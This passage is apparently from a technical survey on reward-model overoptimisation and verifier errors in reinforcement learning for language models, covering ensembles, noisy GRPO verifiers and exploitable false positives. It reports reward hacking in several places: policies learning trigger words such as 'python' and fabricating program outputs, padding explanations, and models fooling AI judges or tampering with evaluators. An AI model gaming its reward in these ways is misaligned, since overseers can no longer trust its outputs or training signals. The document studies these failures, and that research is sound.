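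A developer cannot calculate the right budget from the formula alone, because nobody knows p, which represents how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to another. Dividing p by ten lowers the budget by about 2.3 nats. The formula is more useful for adjusting a working budget when the amount of data changes.

The theory also explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proofs assume a proxy that is a Bayes estimate, meaning it scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising this proxy harder cannot lower expected gold reward. Trained reward models are not Bayes estimates and can be confidently wrong about answers unlike any in their data, which is why exceeding the budget can lower true reward as well as fail to raise it.

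### Testing the law with clean and noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each and paired them to give 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to make each larger training set.

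They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. Under the theory, this peak should grow linearly with √log M.

The noisy version of the experiment sampled the gold model's choices between answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives the share of variation in peak gold reward explained by a straight line in √log M.

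| Proxy size | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| 4 billion | 97.2% | not tested |

The prediction fits the results well, but the experiment does not establish the square root specifically. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fits almost equally well with clean labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones (95.4%), and neither difference is statistically significant. Growth proportional to √M fits much worse, at 80.3% with clean labels and 77.5% with noisy ones. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The result also held with an idealised form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-n.

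Noise could lower the peaks a lot and still leave them following the same kind of curve, so a good fit does not show that noise did little damage. The paper plots the gold reward of the smallest proxy with clean and with noisy labels but does not quantify how far noise lowers the peak. Aouad and colleagues suggest that results with noisy labels fit the prediction less closely because the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

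The experiment also differs from the theory in how the noise can average out. Each answer appears in many comparisons in the proof of the lower bound but only one in the experiment, so no second label can correct a wrong one in the experiment. The reward model instead has to learn from many different answers which features the gold model tends to prefer. The good fit suggests that reward models can do this, at least for noise that mostly affects close pairs.

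*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested more severe noise by replacing training labels with arbitrary ones. Replacing a quarter of the labels did little damage. With half replaced, the reward model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. With all of them replaced, it scored 0.532, where 0.5 is chance. But these scores measure accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, and *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can choose very different answers under optimisation.

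In all the experiments with a gold model, a clean label is one that matches the gold model's score. Human labels, however, can be consistent and still wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people who watched it may well have agreed, so collecting more labels from them would not have exposed the mistake.

### Averaging several reward models

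If noisy or scarce labels leave each reward model with different errors, combining several models should cancel some of them. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ensembles of five small reward models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained one set of ensembles on clean labels and another on data with 25% of the labels reversed. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

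- take the average;
- take the lowest of the five scores;
- take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement among the five.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles reached a higher final gold reward than single reward models, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the plain average of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty did not.

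All five models had learned from the same reversed labels and differed only in their random seeds, so averaging could cancel only errors that depended on the seed. The success of the two cautious rules suggests that the models' scores often differed on the answers whose average score was too high.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

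*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion in the same year, using human labels and varying the models in its ensembles more thoroughly. Each ensemble had five reward models. In some ensembles the models differed only in their final training on preferences, while in others they also differed in their pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In a test on summarising online posts, a larger reward model rated the summary selected by a single reward model above the original policy's summary in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles that did not.

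Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining showed overoptimisation least often, but their members still shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so correcting wrong labels would probably not have removed the error. Summaries doubled in length when the policy trained for quality, and they lost much of their numerical detail when it trained for factual accuracy. The paper's explanation is that reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

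Reinforcement learning magnifies such shared errors. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). If every reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, then relative to correctly scored answers, the policy produces it e^(1/λ) times as often as it should. This factor is 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Adding more models does not help, because the theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that averaging n models reduces only the effect of errors they do not share, at a rate of 1/√n.

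Ensembles are also expensive, and the cheaper versions share more between members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that put several scoring layers on a single network, add small trainable modules to it, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. Shared pretraining already gives members some errors in common, so members built on one network are likely to have more.

Using models from different developers does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. The reward was the average confidence of four models that a solution was right: the model in training and three others from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the average reward kept rising. The reward did not depend on preference labels,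 so label noise cannot explain the decline.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that developers cannot detect shared errors by watching for disagreement within the ensemble. Suppose every reward model overrates confident answers by 2 points. Their scores are then exactly what accurate models would give if confident answers really were 2 points better. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, and averaging already reduces those. To detect shared errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as known correct solutions.

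Afrin and Shihab tested averaging with five reward models and 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. Compared with using one model, averaging all five greatly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen solutions. The choices improved much less. Averaging picked a correct solution for 10% of the test problems, compared with about 7% for single models, although 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the attempts. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the average. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger models.

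In another test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another reward model instead of the truth. Whenever this reference model underrates an answer, all four appear to overrate it, so random noise in the reference looks the same as an error the four share.

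## How much random error can a training checker make before learning fails?

A model can learn from a verifier that makes random errors as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In theory, a higher error rate only slows learning, but in training runs of practical length, a high error rate usually also lowers the accuracy the model reaches.

### Learning from accepted and rejected answers

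Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16.
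2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

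A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The Youden index combines the two:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0.

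### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how the model's accuracy on a single question changes during training. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and suppose the verifier's errors strike at random. Correct answers then have an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong answers have an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is J. GRPO subtracts the same average from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, so in a large group

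average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ(p)

Here σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If q is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, then

q = (1 − false-negative rate) − J·p

σ(p) = √(q(1 − q))

The next step is to find how this difference changes p. Suppose a single adjustable number z controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An average update lowers z in proportion to p(1 − p) · J/σ(p), because the algorithm can only compare correct and wrong answers if the model produces both. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, this gives

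dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, which leaves three cases:

- If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model gets worse.

A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones has a J of −0.1. Training with it makes the model worse because it rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. The equation also shows that a model that never solves a question (p = 1) cannot learn it, even from a perfect verifier.

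Real models have several ways to get a question right or wrong. Rad and colleagues show that having several affects the speed of learning but not its direction. If J is positive, the correct approach that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the other correct ones.

Ordinary verifiers have a J well above zero. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. One can infer little from these rates about errors that a model can learn to trigger.

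### How much slower is learning with errors?

Suppose one verifier makes both kinds of error 20% of the time (J = 0.6) and another makes both 40% of the time (J = 0.2). Once p is small, the equation has the approximate solution

p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the rewards when every answer is correct. It is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40 for the first verifier and √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 for the second. Dividing by J gives 0.67 and 2.45, so the second verifier needs about 3.7 times as many steps to reach the same low error rate. In both cases p eventually goes to zero.

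Solving the full equation from a starting point of p = 0.5 gives these training times, in units of 1/η:

| Rate of each error | J | Until 10% wrong | Until 1% wrong | Until 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5.3 | 20 | 63 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 10 | 75 | 680 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 33 | 266 | 2,480 |

Training with a verifier that has 20% errors takes about twice as long as training with a perfect one to reach 10% wrong answers, but 11 times as long to reach 0.1%. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that halving J roughly doubles the training time therefore becomes too optimistic as the model improves.

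The difference in average advantage equals its value under a perfect verifier multiplied by the correlation between verdict and correctness, which is

J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

When a checker misjudges 20% of answers at random, the correlation between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.6 if half the answers are wrong and only 0.15 if 1% are wrong. This is another case of range restriction. When nearly every answer is correct, most rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

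### A test of the threshold

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
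| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but at J = 0.3 the model gained only 1.8 to 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for clean training. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that 1,410 steps are too few to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

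The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas suggest the opposite. Without false negatives, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², which is faster than 1/t.

The standard deviation σ(p) explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, J/σ(p) is 1.56 with only false negatives but 0.68 with only false positives. A verifier with many false positives accepts most of a weak model's answers, so acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is correct, whereas a verifier with only false negatives accepts few answers, all of them correct. The equation predicts that false negatives become worse once the model gets more than half its answers right, so this experiment does not show that false positives are always worse.

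*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested 25 combinations of the rates at which a checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, but its design could not separate the effects of the two errors. For each group of answers, one random draw decided whether to reject all the correct answers, and another decided whether to accept all the wrong ones. If either error occurred alone, every answer in the group received the same reward, so the group had no effect on training.

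### Does training reach the same end?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the verdict on every answer to a random share of them. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean training. Accuracy levelled off within 150 steps in both cases. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

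This result is weaker evidence about the verifier than it seems. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space for an answer. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, which mainly had to reinforce that behavior. The noisy verdicts must still have carried some useful information, because the run with 50% flips failed.

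Some models improve even when J is zero. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the model had already seen the test, because it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each.

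Llama-3.1-8B tolerates much less error. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They attribute this to its weak reasoning ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a broader explanation, that tolerance depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. Random rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics, but they helped both it and Qwen2.5-7B on some logic tasks where the models were already strong.

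Rad and colleagues' equation cannot account for this collapse because it describes only the average path of training. Training on a limited number of sampled answers adds random fluctuations to that path. When a model is almost always wrong, its average progress is tiny and these fluctuations can easily outweigh it. This may be what happened to Llama, though nobody has tested it. Lv and colleagues also used PPO, an older training method that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of the group's average.

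For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues replaced the verifier with reward models of different accuracy. Training with a 75% accurate reward model worked nearly as well as with an 85% accurate one, but training with a 65% accurate one worked much worse. The least accurate model also gave more similar scores to different answers, so its error rate may not be the only reason training with it worked worse.

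### Flipping a whole group or single answers

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They flipped all the test results for a random share of groups, chosen anew each time, so the error was redrawn noise. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, minus a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

| Groups flipped | J | Score late in training |
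|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

Each row averages four to six runs. At error rates up to 20%, the losses are small enough to be chance, though the real loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. At 40%, the loss is 8 points, and it was still 8 points when Plesner and colleagues compared the best scores from all runs, including those that trained for longer. The loss therefore seems unlikely to disappear quickly with more training, but it could eventually.

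The runs with 50% flips improved at first, from 0.487 to an average peak of 0.599. Plesner and colleagues did not flip the penalty for missing code, so the model could still learn to present its answers properly.

Flipping individual answers or test results did more damage than flipping whole groups. Flipping 10% of answers independently lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and flipping 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Flipping 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, but most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

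The difference follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage A but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A = J·A

Independent flips also multiply the average reward difference between correct and wrong answers by J, but they increase the standard deviation of rewards that GRPO divides by. The table shows the difference in average advantage when 10% of rewards are flipped.

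| Share of answers wrong | No flips | Whole groups flipped | Single answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 |

Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping single answers would only slow learning and have little effect on final performance.

Real errors probably lie between these extremes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which a rule-based checker's mistakes were correlated at 0.53 among answers to the same question, perhaps partly because some questions are harder to check. But a checker that rejects answers because of their format rejects correct ones along with wrong ones, whereas these experiments reversed the whole group's rewards. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, that group has no effect on training.

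### Why a KL penalty lowers the final accuracy

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also found that random errors can seriously harm training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, independent random flips lowered their models' accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning showed up as lower accuracy. They also left out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

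Their training also included a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy however long training continues. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and errors weaken the reward that pulls it away. If a is the probability of a correct answer and a₀ its value in the original model, training settles where

log(a/(1 − a)) = log(a₀/(1 − a₀)) + J/(βσ)

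Here β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at that accuracy. For a model that starts at 50%, the final accuracies are:

| Rate of each error | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% |

A strong penalty can therefore turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of accuracy, but a weak one has little effect unless J is close to zero. Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion, and they predict equal final accuracy only for training without the penalty.

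### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the rewards on average. The simplest correction replaces each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, an accepted answer counts as 1.33 and a rejected one as −0.33. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

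However, the correction makes individual rewards less reliable. The corrected reward for a correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.67 when the checker is wrong 20% of the time and 2.45 when it is wrong 40% of the time. Developers apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another does not change the advantages.

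If the error rates are the same for every question, the correction makes all reward-based updates 1/J times as large on average. A higher learning rate combined with a weaker KL penalty would do the same. The correction can achieve more if error rates differ between questions and the developer knows how they differ.

Another kind of correction needs only the false-negative rate. One such rule scores an accepted answer as the false-negative rate and a rejected one as that rate minus 1. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones −J, so the update points in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* describes how Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. When they made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, this kind of correction raised the score from 20.4 to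 31.2.

Gains with real verifiers are smaller. Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

Both kinds of correction assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, the reference solutions contained the same kinds of mistakes the model typically makes, and the correction based on false negatives failed even when it used the true error rates. No published experiment has tested either correction on false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

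## Why can a rare but predictable error do more harm than frequent random ones?

A model can learn to produce the feature that triggers a predictable error, so training can turn a rare error into a constant one. The model can't learn to trigger random errors, because they don't depend on what it writes.

Suppose two verifiers accept every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. One accepts wrong answers at random, while the other accepts any wrong answer that contains the word "clearly", which appears in 10% of the model's wrong answers. Before training, their error rates are identical, and both have a Youden index of 0.9.

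Under the random verifier, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average however the model words it, so the model can earn more only by answering correctly. Under the keyword verifier, a wrong answer that contains "clearly" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, while other wrong answers earn 0. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate. If every answer ends up containing the word, the verifier accepts them all and its Youden index is 0.

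An exploitable false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts because of a feature the policy can learn to produce. A predictable false negative is usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid the feature that causes it.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of error on sums such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133, which the models had to work out in writing. Because a program can calculate the exact result, the researchers could corrupt the training reward and still track true accuracy. They trained base models from the Qwen and OLMo families for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new sums.

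| Error in the training verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack a formatting mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
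| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen learned to open with that word and then worked out the sum much as before. With "python", it learned to write Python code it couldn't run, then made up an output and gave that as its answer. Even with 16 attempts at each sum, the "python" model solved 4% of the sums at least once, compared with 86% for the untrained Qwen model.

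The plateaus arise because the training signal disappears. By about step 50, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer, and a group of answers that all get the same reward doesn't change the model.

In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the original, yet models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided error pushes the model to consistently over- or underestimate.

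Even an extreme false-negative rate did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen at first received almost no reward, then learned to answer in Chinese and improved. False negatives can still stop progress if the model cannot avoid them, for example if the verifier rejects every answer to questions on one subject.

### Which triggers does a policy pick up?

To explain why "python" did so much more damage than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier:

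C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and one is correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage on this question is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58. If it appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

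They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
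| "to the result" | about 0.25 | 12.1% | 68% |

A verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the phrase "reason step by" initially accepted far fewer wrong answers than one that accepted half of them at random, because only about one answer in eight contained the phrase. The random verifier did little damage. The phrase comes from the prompt's instructions, however, and the model trained with the first verifier learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering.

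The survey *Checking the Checkers* summarises the result as a product, conditional advantage times initial frequency. For "reason step by" this is −0.13 × 0.128 = −0.017, and for "let me verify" it is −0.14 × 0.059 = −0.008. The product correctly identifies the more dangerous of these two phrases. It does not rank all four, since "let me verify" has a negative product but ended with a higher accuracy than both phrases with positive ones. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and their results fit a rule with three cases:

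- A frequent trigger that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse.
- A rare trigger that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear.
- A trigger that goes with correct answers spreads along with them and leads to a plateau.

A formula in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) helps to explain why frequency matters. Suppose a model learns each question separately, and the verifier accepts two answers to a question, which the model gives with probabilities π₁ and π₂. If V is the total probability of an accepted answer, then log(π₁/π₂) changes at a rate proportional to

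(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

When two answers earn the same reward, training widens the gap between them in favor of the one the model already gives more often. This happens, for example, if the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 6% of the time.

A trigger must also work reliably. When "python" earned the reward in 80% of cases, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on which answers are truly correct, not on how often the trigger works. A more likely reason is that, with the 50% trigger, a wrong answer containing it earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earns 1. Once the model's average reward exceeds 0.5, a wrong answer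 has a negative expected advantage even with the trigger. With the 80% trigger, the average reward must exceed 0.8 for this to happen.

Whether a flawed verifier does harm can depend on the model being trained. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model collapsed just as the smaller ones had. All of these experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem, and each phrase was tested in only one training run.

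### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model's accuracy is

accuracy = p(1 − q)

Suppose p is 50% and q is 20%, so accuracy is 40%. If training raises p to 60%, accuracy improves as long as q stays below a third. If q rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 36% while the reward has gone up. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state this as a condition on the rates of change. Accuracy falls at any moment when

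p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

In the "Certainly" experiment, the verifier eventually accepted almost everything, and about 36% of what it accepted was wrong. Accuracy had still tripled from its starting point. With "python", q exceeded 99%.

Moya and colleagues also work out when q grows. They divide answers into correct ones (G), accepted wrong ones (H) and rejected ones (N), and for each group they take the direction s in which a change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of that group. If training follows the exact average reward in tiny steps, q grows whenever

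(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q. Accepted errors therefore reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among the rewarded answers, the more they influence the next update. The first term is positive if the traits that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even stronger in accepted errors. For instance, correct answers might sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors more confident still. If the first term is negative enough, q does not grow.

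A developer who sees only the verifier's verdicts cannot tell whether it is accepting wrong answers, because the verdicts and the training run would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from this record alone, and that no correction based on it can be sure to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. They propose checking whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct and adjusting the training updates accordingly. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in accuracy.

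Using an exact verifier on some steps also helped in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. With one on every tenth step, performance mostly improved late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

The proof shows that the gap can't be detected from the verdicts, so measuring it requires a task whose correct answers can be computed. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built one from rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. The model had to name which features of a request, such as the user's role, had decided the outcome. A program checked all 124,416 possible requests to compute which features mattered. The true score rewarded the model for naming relevant features and penalised it for naming irrelevant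 ones.

One weakened verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one run the number of features it named rose from about six to between seven and eight. Its true score on new rules in that run fell from 0.73 to 0.67, although the weakened verifier scored it at 0.94. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87 on average.

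### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Egashira et al. and Arunkumar et al. added the errors deliberately. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task. Of an untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15% failed the extended ones.

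Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks. He rewarded it for passing the original tests in five runs and for passing the extended tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. He had fixed the main comparison and its criteria before collecting the data.

The runs with the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 other tasks, scored with extended tests, they ended only 0.20 points behind. With 95% confidence, the loss was no more than 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But training had improved the models by only about two points overall, so a loss of 0.75 would still be about a third of the gain.

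This is partly because many of the apparent errors were not errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extended ones, and only 48% were clearly wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as faulty extended tests or time limits.

The genuine errors also made up no larger a share of the rewarded programs at the end of training than at the start, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Their share didn't grow even though training sometimes favoured them. In 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, so the update favoured only those programs.

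Because the errors came from the untrained model, Zhang could predict where they would occur. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per task and calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. The false positives were also concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them.

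Two other small models gave similar results. Their 800-step runs also showed no growth in false positives, though for one model the test could have missed a moderate increase.

### Inherited or amplified?

Zhang's results support the view that a trained model inherits its accepted errors from the starting model. The "python" collapse supports the opposite view, that training amplifies them, as do models that learn to tamper with their evaluators or fool AI judges. Li and colleagues investigated what determines whether errors are inherited or amplified.

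In theory, a model trained with a KL penalty inherits the original model's ratio of correct answers to accepted errors. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers, which get the same reward, doesn't change. If a model starts with 20% correct answers and 5% accepted errors, the ratio is 4 to 1, and once it gives only accepted answers, it will be right 80% of the time.

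Real training departs from this because all questions share the same parameters, so an update on one question affects the others. Let u be the fraction of questions on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and suppose the model is equally likely to give it on all of them. With an average acceptance rate of V, the answer's reward is 1 − V above average where the verifier accepts it and V below average elsewhere. If updates carry over equally between questions, the net push on the answer is

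u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

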